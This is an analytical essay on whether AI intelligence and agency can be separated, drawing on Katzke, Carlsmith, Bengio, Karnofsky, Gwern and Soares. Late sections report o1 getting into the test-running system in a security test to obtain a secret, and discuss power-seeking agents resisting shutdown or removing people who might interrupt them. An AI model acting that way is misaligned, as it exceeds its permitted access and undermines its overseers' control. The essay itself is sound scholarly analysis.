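# Whether General Intelligence and Agency Are Separable, and What That Means for AI Scenarios

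## Fixed features and policy levers in AI scenario planning

General intelligence is the ability to understand and solve problems across many domains. Agency is making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. Humans have both, so it is easy to think of them as one thing. Researchers who study the long-term risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether the two can be separated in AI systems.

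A non-agentic predictor estimates what is true or likely without choosing its answers for their effects. Suppose one could reason better than every living scientist. It could find the design flaw in a failed drug trial from the trial's records, or rank the possible explanations for a puzzling measurement, with sound odds on each. But it would pursue no goals, so it would not skew an estimate to get a follow-up study funded or ask for more computers to do better next time, and it would be idle between questions. Nobody has yet shown whether a predictor that good is possible. A working scientist also decides which experiment to run next and keeps to a line of enquiry for months, and a machine that can do the same may already count as pursuing a goal.

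Plans about AI depend a good deal on whether the bundling claim is true. This is the claim that a system with enough general intelligence will also have substantial agency. If it is true, a society that builds very intelligent machines has also built agents, whether or not it wanted them. Otherwise, someone can choose to build the intelligence without the agency, and the next question is who makes that choice.

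### Planning for several futures

Katzke (2024), in *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, classed the relationship between general intelligence and agency as a rigid feature of the world, one that planners can discover but not change. He wrote the piece for Convergence Analysis, which researches existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of human control over the future). He made this point while arguing for scenario planning, a group of methods for judging strategies under uncertainty. Planners work out how each strategy would fare in several plausible futures, rather than relying on a single prediction.

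Katzke wanted such a method because forecasting, the obvious alternative, had done poorly on AI. Experts disagree so widely that few of them can be close to the truth. Averaging their answers did not solve the problem, because in a large survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, the answers also changed with the wording of the questions. Forecasters usually start by counting how often each outcome occurred in similar past events, but there have been no earlier transitions to very powerful AI to count. According to one analysis, participants in a 2019 tournament on AI progress run by the forecasting platform Metaculus narrowly beat chance. Mühlbacher and Scoblic, who looked at a different set of questions, judged the platform's record more favorably but agreed that questions about AI are harder than most. The Forecasting Research Institute had superforecasters (people with a history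 of unusually accurate predictions) and subject experts debate existential risks for months, with incentives to persuade one another, but their estimates on AI did not converge.

Katzke concludes from that evidence only that a strategy should not depend on a single forecast. The evidence is a few years old, and it would not justify giving up on forecasts. *AI Clarity*, the research agenda that followed (Bullock, Katzke and colleagues, 2024), divides scenario planning into exploring possible futures and evaluating strategies across them.

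The simplest version of scenario planning varies only one thing, such as when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with human-level competence in every domain) arrives. Katzke cites the economist Anton Korinek, who considered three futures: business as usual, AGI in about twenty years, and AGI in about five. A treaty that takes a decade to negotiate would be ready before AGI in the twenty-year future but about five years too late in the five-year one. A government considering such a treaty can therefore ask forecasters how likely AGI is within ten years. Katzke calls scenario planning a complement to forecasting because it helps identify the questions worth forecasting.

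Other organisations have since used the method. *The future of AI*, a study by the European think tank CFG with a content cutoff of April 2025, describes five futures, from a new AI winter (a collapse of interest and funding) to an intelligence explosion. It is meant to let policymakers test a policy against each one. CFG took part in a network of scenario researchers that Convergence Analysis founded.

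### Facts to discover and things to decide

In this literature, a scenario is a combination of values for a set of strategic parameters. Katzke borrowed the term "strategic parameter" from Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI law and governance, who used it in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* for the features of the world that most shape the problem of governing advanced AI. These parameters determine which interventions are appropriate, necessary, viable or beneficial, and people often favour different strategies because they hold different views about them. For example, the time until transformative AI is a strategic parameter because some policies take longer than others to work, whereas the number of AI researchers who play chess is not, since no sensible strategy depends on it.

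Maas's companion review, *Advanced AI Governance*, divides these parameters into three kinds. Technical parameters concern what AI will be able to do, when, and how hard it will be to make it behave as intended. Deployment parameters concern who will build advanced systems and how those people will use them. Governance parameters concern which interventions are likely to work, when and why. The relationship between intelligence and agency is partly a technical matter, but how agentic the world's AI systems turn out to be also depends on what developers decide to build and what customers will pay for, which are deployment parameters. Some of the confusion over whether agency is "fixed" comes from failing to distinguish the technical question from the deployment one.

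Katzke added a scale for parameters. At one end are those that describe a rigid feature of the world; his example is the relationship between general intelligence and agency. At the other end are those that describe the status of an active policy agenda, such as whether international AI safety standards exist. A parameter near the rigid end is a fixed parameter, whose value the actor in question can discover but not change. A parameter near the other end is a policy lever, whose value the actor can choose or influence.

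Fixed parameters and policy levers call for different behaviour. With a fixed parameter, it is sensible to estimate the value, fund research that narrows the estimate, and prefer plans that do tolerably well if the estimate is wrong. With a lever, the actor has to decide which value would be best and what reaching it would require. A government that could negotiate safety standards, but instead assigns a 40 per cent chance that they will exist, mistakes a lever for a fixed parameter and tries to predict its own decision. A government makes the opposite mistake if it forbids agency in highly intelligent systems when the bundling claim is true. It has then either banned those systems without saying so or written a rule that nobody can keep.

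Where a parameter sits on the scale depends on the actor. As Katzke writes, "a rigid parameter for one actor might be a lever for another." The large AI powers could together create international safety standards, while a start-up with ten employees has to accept whatever standards exist. Agency might work similarly. A laboratory that trains its own models makes many choices that affect how agentic they become, but a hospital that buys diagnostic software makes almost none.

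Maas uses "lever" in a different sense, to mean a tool rather than a parameter. A key actor can use a lever to affect the outcome of AI development, other key actors' choices, or the strategic parameters themselves. An actor without a lever, such as the hospital, may still have what Maas calls a pathway, a way to persuade, induce or require a key actor to decide differently. The hospital cannot change how a laboratory trains its models, but a few hundred hospitals might well do so by refusing to buy software that acts without a doctor's approval. The distinction between fixed and changeable features is therefore not sharp, even for one actor at one moment.

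Parameters also move along the scale over time, which Katzke does not discuss. Maas's review contains an example, though he uses it to show how legal definitions go stale. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", with an initial threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips improved so quickly that officials had to revise the threshold six times within a decade, and even then the controls became less and less effective at keeping computing power from American adversaries. Adversaries' access to computing power had been partly a policy lever for Washington, but it came to look much more like a fixed feature.

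A fixed feature can also become a choice. Suppose that nobody now knows how to train a first-rate scientific reasoner without also training it to pursue goals. The agency of such reasoners would then be fixed for every laboratory until some researcher found another method, after which it would be a choice. It could become fixed again later, for instance if whole industries had reorganised around AI agents and would not go back. Maas notes that the critical moments for AI may come long before any public emergency, when early decisions lock in a trajectory. Scenario planners who call a feature fixed should therefore state when it is fixed as well as for whom.

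### How much weight the example can bear

Katzke mentions the relationship between intelligence and agency in a parenthesis, as an example of a rigid parameter. He doesn't argue that it is rigid or say what the relationship is. A rigid relationship might mean that intelligence always comes with agency, or that intelligence can always exist without it. In the second case, developers could decide how much agency to build in. The agency of actual systems would then be a lever, even though nobody could change the underlying relationship.

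It would be unfair to hold Katzke to a parenthetical remark, especially since he soon returned to the subject in an investigation into the role of agency, which Bullock and colleagues list among the programme's work as of April 2024. There he treats whether transformative AI will be agentic by default as an empirical question, and his four concluding scenarios cover both answers. The agenda itself gives an example scenario in which transformative AI arrives through "comprehensive AI services", many task-specific systems instead of a single general agent. A planner who was sure of the bundling claim would have had little reason to include that scenario.

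Writers outside Convergence Analysis have tended to describe agency as something people choose. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) says it is "not at all obvious" whether a system with sufficient cognitive capabilities must be agentic, but that people probably will choose to create increasingly agentic systems as capabilities advance. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025; LLMs are large language models, the kind of system behind current chatbots) goes further and treats the level of agency in new systems as something that needs controlling. I would not read too much into either paper, because developers might choose to build agents even if they could not build equally capable systems without agency, and agency might need controlling even if no one can control it without giving up too much capability.

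### Working definitions

Maas collected 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, and the choice among them can settle the question about agency before anyone examines a system. One definition of AGI on his list is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If general intelligence means that, then a generally intelligent system is autonomous by definition and the bundling claim is close to a truism. "General intelligence" has to refer to competence alone for the question to remain open.

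Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses "intelligence" in roughly this way, for a loose cluster of cognitive abilities that includes planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering. A system can have the planning ability on this list without being an agent, because it can draw up a good plan when asked without ever adopting a plan of its own. A route-finding program, for example, plans journeys only for other people to take.

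The working definition of agency is Carlsmith's definition of "agentic planning", in which a system makes and executes plans, in pursuit of objectives, guided by a model of the world. In his example, someone travelling to New York buys a flight, double-checks when it leaves and wakes up early to pack. The traveller has an objective (being in New York) and a model (flights leave at set times), and carries out a plan that makes sense given that model. Agency in this sense comes in degrees. A thermostat acts to keep a room at a certain temperature, but it has almost no agency because it has next to no model and cannot plan. A system that runs a company for a year would have a high degree of agency. Carlsmith thinks a lack of clarity about abstractions like this is one of the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead, and rival definitions of agency classify some systems differently.

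Goal-directedness, a related term, is a system's tendency to use its capabilities towards a goal, as distinct from how capable it is. A bored chess grandmaster may play worse than a keen amateur, despite being more capable, because the grandmaster is less goal-directed in that game.

Power-seeking is gaining or keeping resources, options or control as a means to some other goal. Carlsmith hypothesizes that sufficiently intelligent and strategic agents will by default have reasons to seek power whatever their final goals, because power helps with most objectives. A system assigned to cure a disease could use more money and laboratories, and it cannot finish the job if someone switches it off. Carlsmith contrasts power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread or to resist the people containing it.

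His argument concerns systems that combine advanced capability with agentic planning and "strategic awareness", an accurate enough picture of what gaining power over people would bring about. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 per cent. Both figures are his own rough judgements, and he calls the first highly unstable. The bundling claim matters to planners because his argument applies only to systems with agentic planning, although people could still misuse a very capable system that planned nothing.

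Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Some authors on Maas's list instead define it by a number, such as a tenfold acceleration in the growth rate of the world economy. Both definitions concern AI's effect on society and don't specify what kind of system produces it, so widespread use of non-agentic predictors could in principle qualify.

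### How a language model comes to act

Most current AI agents start out as large language models, and developers build them in stages that affect agency differently. In the first stage, pretraining, a neural network predicts the next word fragment at each point in an enormous quantity of text. The training procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the fragment that came next more probable. A network that gets good at this can continue nearly any text, including text in which people reason, scheme and plan, but pretraining rewards it only for predicting text, not for achieving outcomes.

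In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, such as repairing a faulty program, and a scoring rule or a human judge rates the result. Training then makes the choices that led to high scores more likely, including sequences of steps that no person demonstrated.

A scaffold is ordinary software around the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the word for an agent's tools and the code that combines them with the model. According to the report, these help the agent interact with the world, make plans, remember details and pursue goals with much less human oversight. Typically, the software gives the model a goal and a record of events so far, the model proposes an action, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the record. This cycle repeats until the job is finished. The report describes Manus, a commercial agent that automates web searches, software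 development and online purchases.

The same model can thus be used in a system that only answers questions or in one that spends money. It is unclear how well the first system's behaviour predicts the second's. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues against assuming that it does, because a questionnaire gives a model a single short, ready-made description of a usually hypothetical situation, whereas an agent interacts with an environment through its scaffold. The paper acknowledges that its own evidence is preliminary and treats the question as open.

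The scaffold is the part of an agent that is easiest to think of as a policy lever, since a developer can leave it off. Tendencies that training has put into the model itself are harder to remove. If a developer has published a model for anyone to download, leaving off the scaffold does little to stop the model from being used as an agent, because somebody else can write one.

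## What it would mean for the link to be fixed

The link between intelligence and agency would be fixed if the definition of intelligence already included agency, or if it were mathematically impossible to have one without the other. In either case, a developer could not leave out agency the way they can leave off a scaffold. The two reasons are very different, and telling them apart starts with what people mean by "intelligence" and "agency".

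Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used rival definitions of AGI to judge the claim that current systems already qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim passed if AGI meant good task performance, but failed if it meant efficient learning or a human-like profile of abilities on psychological tests. The claim couldn't be judged under the economic definition because nobody had the necessary data on AI replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so the individual verdicts deserve only modest weight, but the definitions plainly measure different things.

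### Intelligence as success in reaching goals

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, built goals into the definition openly. They collected definitions by psychologists and noticed that many of them concern an individual's capacity to succeed or profit, which implies having some goal. Their own summary is that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and they turned it into a formula:

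$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action based on everything observed and done so far. After each action, the environment, μ, returns an observation and a reward, which is a number for how good the agent's situation is. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K(μ), the environment's complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, 2^−K(μ), so simpler environments count for more. The sum runs over E, the set of all such environments that a computer program can describe, and the result, Υ, is the agent's intelligence.

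Suppose that one environment takes 10 bits to describe and another takes 30. A perfect result adds about a thousandth to the agent's score in the first and about a billionth in the second. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played world-class chess and did nothing else, therefore gets a very low score. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because that learner has some success in a great many simple environments.

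The formula excludes intelligence without agency, mainly because of how it scores systems. It scores only agents, but Legg and Hutter apply that word to any rule that produces outputs, even a program that prints the digits of a number. In one of their environments, a playground slide, resting at the bottom earns a little reward, climbing earns none, and sliding down afterwards earns more. A system that never chose its outputs for their effects would climb only by accident. To score highly overall, a system has to act as if it wanted reward in nearly every environment simple enough to count much toward the total.

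*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to a different part of the formula, the preference for simplicity behind its weights. It endorses the connection between intelligence and decision making. Changing the weights would not separate intelligence from agency, because the total would still consist of rewards for decisions.

Legg and Hutter allowed that something might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" without having an objective, but they set the possibility aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. That seems too quick, because a predictor that answers hard questions well is useful, and anyone can observe how good its answers are. Legg and Hutter could reply that answering correctly is the predictor's goal, but in that sense a pocket calculator has goals too, and the bundling claim would no longer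 help anyone decide what to worry about.

### Intelligence as learning or prediction

Other definitions leave the question open. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over a range of tasks. The measure adjusts for what a system knew at the start, how much practice it had and how much the test differs from the practice. If two systems start with similar knowledge and practise for equally long, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

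In Chollet's formal set-up, a learning system writes a program for a task, the task scores the program's response, and the system uses the feedback to revise itself. After many rounds, the final program has to handle new situations without the learning system. The task can be a video game, but it can also be sorting labelled images, where the program's answers need not affect what comes next. Chollet explicitly declines to model why the system should pursue good scores. He also denies that his definition of intelligence is the "one true" definition.

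A single extra factor can bring something close to agency back into a measure of intelligence. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a paper on the theory of agency, starts from Chollet's measure and divides the skill a system gains by the data, energy, development and time used to gain it. It then multiplies the result by the system's viability, roughly how well the system maintains the conditions of its own existence. A brilliant predictor that did nothing to keep itself going would score close to zero. This may be a sensible way to compare machines with living things, which is the paper's purpose, but systems with high scores will look after themselves because the measure requires it.

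Definitions of intelligence as accurate prediction have a similar history. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six definitions and finds that predictive ability explains a lot and is practical to test. But Chen objects that it does not explain how predictions lead to behaviour or benefit, and so adds a second component, the ability to benefit from one's predictions. A weather model could be highly intelligent by predictive ability alone, but the second component seems to require that it also have something at stake, or at least some use of its own for the forecast.

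### What counts as an agent

Definitions of agency also affect the answer, and they differ on whether anyone could detect agency before a system goes into use.

Philosophers usually explain action by the mental states behind it. In the simplest version, a desire and a belief together cause a person to act. For example, a chemist who wants tea and believes there is a kettle down the corridor goes there. Michael Bratman argued that intentions are separate from desires and beliefs. A desire can be outweighed by other desires without anything having gone wrong, whereas an intention stays in force until there is a reason to reconsider it, and it requires further planning. A chemist who intends to present results on Friday has to finish the slides by then. Beliefs, desires and intentions correspond closely to the world model, objectives and plans in Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning.

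If agency consists of such internal states, engineers could in principle look for them before releasing a system. This is fairly easy in some systems, such as a reinforcement learning program, which has an explicit reward function that works rather like a desire. Large neural networks are harder to inspect because nobody has labelled their parts. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, a philosophical paper on machine agency, concedes that a chipmaker might see little difference between an agent's beliefs and its desires.

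The paper nevertheless uses that difference to argue that intelligence cannot turn into general agency on its own. Beliefs are like a map and desires are like destinations, and a better map does not give a traveller somewhere new to go. Observation can correct a belief, as when someone looks out of the window to see whether it is raining, but a new desire has to come from an existing one or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection. AlphaZero, a program with superhuman skill at chess, will therefore never start to want paper clips just by getting better at chess. This argument gives good reason to doubt that agency appears by itself in a finished system, but much weaker reason to expect that capable systems will lack agency, because training is itself an outside influence. A developer who trains a model on thousands of varied tasks might give it broad desires without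 meaning to.

The paper's view of desire comes from Daniel Dennett and leads to a different way of detecting agency. Taking Dennett's "intentional stance" means predicting something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. If this works reliably, the thing is an agent, whatever its internal structure. Chess players predict a chess program's moves by assuming that it wants to win, and reading its code would not help them. The strategy also works on a thermostat, but someone who knows the wiring gains nothing from it.

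On Dennett's view, developers cannot rule out agency by examining a system's design. They have to watch the system behave, preferably in conditions like those in which it will be used, and they may see agency well before they understand what produces it. They can predict some behavior beforehand, since anyone who trains a program to win games can expect it to act like something that wants to win. But a system that shows no sign of agency in a week of short questions might still show it in a month-long project.

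*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into three pillars, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions open to a system, and so its capacity to change the world. Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others, all else being equal. Removing any one of the three removes the agency. The paper's example of an intelligent being without affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who is almost completely paralysed. Many such patients can communicate with their eyes, which suggests that affordances are hard to remove entirely. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system confined to an isolated computer likewise keeps some influence through the people who read its output.

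Intelligence, goals and affordances contribute to agency more like factors in a product than terms in a sum. More intelligence makes an existing agent more agentic, but it doesn't make a system without goals an agent. The bundling claim therefore depends on whether goals and affordances tend to accompany intelligence, and can't be true by definition.

Goal-directedness in this sense can be very slight. Suppose a program estimates whether chemical compounds are toxic. If its developers train it to match the data, it should report 50 per cent for a compound with an even chance of being toxic. If they count every toxic example twice in training, it will report about 67 per cent for the same compound. Bengio and colleagues would say that the weighted program has a preference and the unweighted one does not, though hardly anyone would call either an agent.

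Before release, developers could check each pillar separately by listing a system's tools and permissions, testing its knowledge and reasoning, and examining what its training rewarded. The list is the easiest check to do, but it goes out of date the fastest because customers can connect the system to new tools. Bengio and colleagues' own proposal, a non-agentic "Scientist AI", limits both affordances and goal-directedness in case one safeguard fails.

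Other papers divide agency into more than three parts. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) lists seven capacities, including planning, learning from feedback and autonomy, and describes each system by a profile instead of a single rank. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) uses five dimensions and notes that the leading companies define "agent" differently. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", whereas Anthropic requires the language model to direct its own process and use of tools. A fixed script that books flights and consults a language model only at set points would seem to be an agent under OpenAI's definition but not under Anthropic's.

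### Four ways the link could hold

When people say that intelligence and agency go together, they may mean any of four things: that the link is true by definition, that some tasks make it mathematically or physically necessary, that current training methods strongly tend to produce both, or that people choose to build both. A system that only answers chemistry questions is a useful test of each claim, provided that the underlying model is broadly competent and people merely use it narrowly. A model that knew only chemistry would tell us little about general intelligence.

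No experiment could refute a link that holds by definition. Critics can only object that the definition fits ordinary usage badly or hides a distinction that people need. Redefining the words can change the link, but it doesn't change any machine. The chemistry system has little intelligence by Legg and Hutter's measure, because it gets almost no reward in environments that call for action, but it could have a great deal by Chollet's. This difference may not matter to the chemists who use the system, but it might matter to a government. A treaty that used Legg and Hutter's definition to restrict "highly intelligent" systems would not cover this one, even if it had extensive knowledge of nerve agents.

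Necessity is the stronger claim that no system could do certain tasks well without agency, however its developers built it. One system that did such a task equally well without agency would refute the claim for that task. If the claim is true, people who want to avoid agency have to give up those tasks or do them themselves. Of the four, only necessity would fix the link for every actor at all times.

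The chemistry system probably needs no agency to predict whether a familiar compound dissolves in water. AlphaFold does the considerably harder task of predicting protein structures, and Chai and Railton note that people do not usually count it as an agent because it only predicts. It is less clear whether a system without agency could answer a question about an entirely new catalyst, since someone may have to run experiments. Chai and Railton argue that agency is central to how systems become more intelligent because action is a primary way of learning. They point to AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself and improved as its designers removed human input, and to evolution, in which intelligence and agency developed together.

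Neither example shows that intelligence requires agency. AlphaZero shows only that acting is a very good way to learn a game. Evolution could hardly have produced intelligence without agency, because every organism had to feed itself and reproduce, but engineers can keep a machine running. Human chemists could also carry out the experiments and give the system the results. Bengio and colleagues argue that probabilistic predictions are enough to design good experiments, without an agent trained by reinforcement learning. Even if learning chemistry did require action, the finished system might not need to act. Chollet distinguishes the system that learns from the program it produces, which allows for an agentic learner that produces a program with no agency. Whether this would work for the hardest questions in chemistry is unknown, and building such a system would provide far better evidence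 than proposing another definition.

The link could also be a strong tendency of training methods, without being necessary. Bengio and colleagues think that pretraining alone does not make a language model goal-directed, but that instruction tuning (further training to follow requests) and reinforcement learning typically do. A single exception would not refute a tendency. Researchers would have to compare many models and find that goal-directedness does not rise with capability, or that it rises only where the training rewarded it. Those who design training methods could change the tendency, but customers could do little except choose a different product.

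What the chemistry system learns would depend largely on how its answers are graded. If chemists rate them, training will favour answers that chemists like, and they may prefer a confident prediction about a reaction to an admission that the evidence is thin. If the developers instead compare its stated probabilities with measured results and reward only accuracy, pleasing people earns no reward. Even in the first case, a habit of pleasing chemists might not amount to a goal that the system would pursue by other means, such as discouraging them from checking its work.

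Finally, agency may be common in capable systems because people want it there. Chai and Railton cite a survey by IBM and Morning Consult of 1,000 developers of business AI, in which 99 per cent were exploring or developing agents. That is good evidence of demand, but it does not show that the developers had an alternative. The idea that agency is simply a choice would be weaker if agency kept appearing in systems whose builders tried to leave it out, or if leaving it out always made systems much less capable. If agency is a choice, developers, customers and governments can change the outcome, though perhaps only by acting together.

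Someone other than the chemistry system's developer may make that choice. A customer could add a scaffold that passes the system's suggested experiments to a laboratory robot. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn even their Scientist AI into an agent in much this way, deliberately or not.

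## Arguments that high capability requires agency

Holden Karnofsky made an early proposal for intelligence without agency in 2012, when he was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He was considering whether donors should support the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI. Karnofsky (2012) objected that the institute simply assumed such an AI would be an agent. He thought it could work like Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one but does not drive the car.

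Karnofsky wrote that tools and agents differ in their instructions. Both first calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given the data they already have. A tool then explains the result to a user, whereas an agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave the execution out. Karnofsky suspected, without high confidence, that intelligence always involves separable steps like these. The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, thought he was wrong about tools but agreed that the institute had never answered the point clearly in writing.

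Karnofsky later became more worried about advanced AI. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he recalled that he had once assumed AI experts had strong reasons for their lack of concern, and that the difference between tools and agents had seemed a good candidate for one. He changed his mind about the experts after getting to know them, but that leaves open whether a tool could be as intelligent as an agent. Four arguments bear on that question.

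### Choosing what to learn from

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, answers Karnofsky directly. Many people had pointed out that customers would prefer agents. Gwern adds that agents will also be more intelligent, for roughly this reason:

1. How much a system learns from a given amount of time and computing power depends on which data it examines, which experiments it runs and what it computes next.
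2. A system that makes these choices in the light of what it has learned so far will do better than one that cannot make them.
3. Making choices for the sake of their results is agency.
4. Therefore, the most intelligent systems will be agents.

The second premise has good mathematical support. Suppose a chemist wants to find the dose, between 0 and 1,000 milligrams, at which a compound becomes toxic, and can test one dose at a time without error. Finding the threshold to within a milligram takes about 1,000 tests if the chemist has to fix all the doses in advance. Ten tests are enough if the chemist can choose each dose after seeing the last result, because testing the midpoint of the remaining range halves it each time, and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In general, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε tests when they are fixed in advance and log(1/ε) when each can depend on earlier results.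 Gwern cites this result from research on active learning, in which a program selects the most informative examples to learn from. Real tests are noisy and the advantage is usually smaller, but gains of 50 per cent or more are possible in some ordinary statistical experiments.

Gwern finds similar choices at every level of a neural network. While computing an answer, a network can give more weight to some parts of its input (the "attention" on which current language models depend) or work longer on a hard question. During training, a program can select useful examples. An image classifier that has seen 99 pictures of dogs and one of a cat needs more cats and would learn little from another hundred dogs. Other programs choose the network's design. At the outermost level, a system acts on its surroundings and learns from what happens. AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, learned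 to play about as well as a professional by predicting moves in records of human games. According to Gwern, playing against itself then made it superhuman, partly because it could explore positions absent from those records.

The third premise is the obvious weakness. The program that halves the range of doses chooses every test for the sake of the result, but it has no goal concerning patients, the chemist or its own future, and it would not try to obtain a bigger laboratory. Attention is even further from agency, since it only multiplies some numbers by larger weights than others. Most of the choices on Gwern's list are also internal to the system. They show that intelligent systems need to allocate their effort well, but a system can do that without having goals about the outside world.

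Gwern also offers a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always behave like a tool by only communicating. It therefore matches the tool where acting is useless and can beat it where acting helps, provided that it has enough data to learn when to refrain and looks far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile. Gwern grants that a reader could accept this and still think the two equally intelligent. The proof also depends on the agent and its user sharing the objective by which the systems are compared. If they do not, the agent's extra actions may make things worse for the user, and the agent may not behave like a tool when the user would prefer one.

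The reply is weaker for experiments in the physical world, where choosing what to learn also means choosing how to act. If training rewards a system for accurate predictions and the system can also act, it might learn to make the world more predictable. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Gwern quotes at length, describes a related worry about tools. Software that searches for a solution may have to plan its search, and a sufficiently clever plan might begin with acquiring more computers and getting rid of anyone who could interrupt. However, the plan would cause harm only if the software had some way to carry it out, and Karnofsky proposed building tools without that ability.

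Karnofsky also answered the argument about data: a tool treats its existing data as fixed, perhaps with a short list of safe ways to look things up. If more data would help, it explains what it would collect and why, and people decide. This preserves much of the benefit of choosing what data to collect, but it is slower. If people account for half the time in each round of experiments, a machine that does its own half instantly can only double the pace. Karnofsky expected people to stop reviewing particular steps once those had proved reliable. Each time they do, the tool takes on a little more of the agent's role, so a laboratory that began with a tool might end up with an agent without deciding to build one.

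*Tools want to become agents* describes a quicker route from tool to agent. If someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available, those resources include the AI itself, which may be far more capable than anything else its owner has. The best plan could therefore be to set the AI to work as an agent. The tool can recommend this without wanting it. The owner can still refuse, but would then be knowingly choosing a worse plan.

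### Persistence on long tasks

By 2023, people had noticed that language models did not seem to want much, and they were asking when those who had predicted agents would admit their mistake. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* that the models of the time were also poor at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects. He thought that the models' apparent lack of wants and their weakness at long tasks were more or less the same fact.

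Soares's first premise is that a long task in the real world runs into obstacles that nobody can list beforehand. His second is that a system can finish such tasks reliably only if it returns to its target after each obstacle, since a system that picked a new target after every setback would seldom reach any of them. He calls this behaviour "wanting" in the behaviourist sense, which involves no claim about feelings or internal states. He concludes that a system that is good at long tasks wants things in that sense.

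Planning everything in advance is not a practical way around this. In an earlier comment, Soares imagined a reasoner doing biological experiments. With only twenty experiments and two possible results for each, a complete plan has to cover 2²⁰ sequences of results, or about a million. It is far easier to include something in the plan that can look at each result and reconsider what to do next.

Soares also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that a system need not pursue the target people trained it for. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans came to want food, warmth and admiring friends, and later invented birth control. An AI system trained to complete projects might similarly acquire a mix of aims that were merely correlated with completing projects during training. If it is very good at getting past obstacles, people who try to switch it off would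 be another obstacle for it to get past.

In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to training. They write that engineers cannot make AI systems docile just by wishing for it, because systems tend to become more driven as training makes them more effective. In one of their examples, OpenAI's model o1 was meant to break into a server and read a secret text as part of a security test, but the server had failed to start. The model found a way into the system that ran the test, started the server itself and made it print the text.

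The best reply is that the system does persist, but only within the task it is given. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, pointed out in the discussion under Soares's post that if a system merely proposes good strategies for whatever its prompt asks, and adapts them to obstacles, people can change what it "wants" by changing the prompt. Arguments for catastrophe depend on a system whose aims people cannot control and that would undermine their tests. Christiano thought that Soares's argument was persuasive mostly because it switched between these two meanings of "want".

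A chess program illustrates the difference. It keeps working toward checkmate however well its opponent plays, so it wants to win in the behaviourist sense. But, as another participant observed, it does nothing to stop an opponent from tipping over the board. It responds only to moves in the game, and only by making moves itself.

Another participant suggested replacing the million-branch plan by asking the system after every experiment which action would now be best. This requires twenty questions instead of a million prepared answers. The system as a whole, including whoever asks the questions, still keeps working until the task is finished. If people ask the questions, they can change the target at any stage or stop asking. If a scaffold asks them automatically, the combination may be an agent even though the model inside it has no lasting goal. This difference matters a great deal for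 safety, but a description of the task doesn't show which kind of system completes it.

The limits of a task are clear in chess but much vaguer in software engineering. Repairing a program involves dealing with broken tools, missing files and refused permissions, so training on such jobs rewards a model for getting around them. The model then has to learn to distinguish obstacles within the task from restrictions that the developers meant it to respect. In the security test, o1 presumably treated the broken server as an ordinary obstacle. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares to some extent, because nobody had told the model to look outside the intended target. However, o1 was still doing what the test asked, and nothing in the episode suggests that it had a goal that extended beyond the test.

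There is some evidence that persistence and competence go together. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) proposes that long autonomous work requires persistence, dexterity and adaptability, and tests models for these traits with simple, automatically generated exercises. Models' scores on one adaptability exercise correlated at 0.95 with their scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, and three other exercises had correlations above 0.8. These results are preliminary. Better models tend to do better at nearly everything, so the correlations do not show that adaptability causes the higher SWE-bench scores. The exercises also did not test whether models kept pursuing anything after a task was over.

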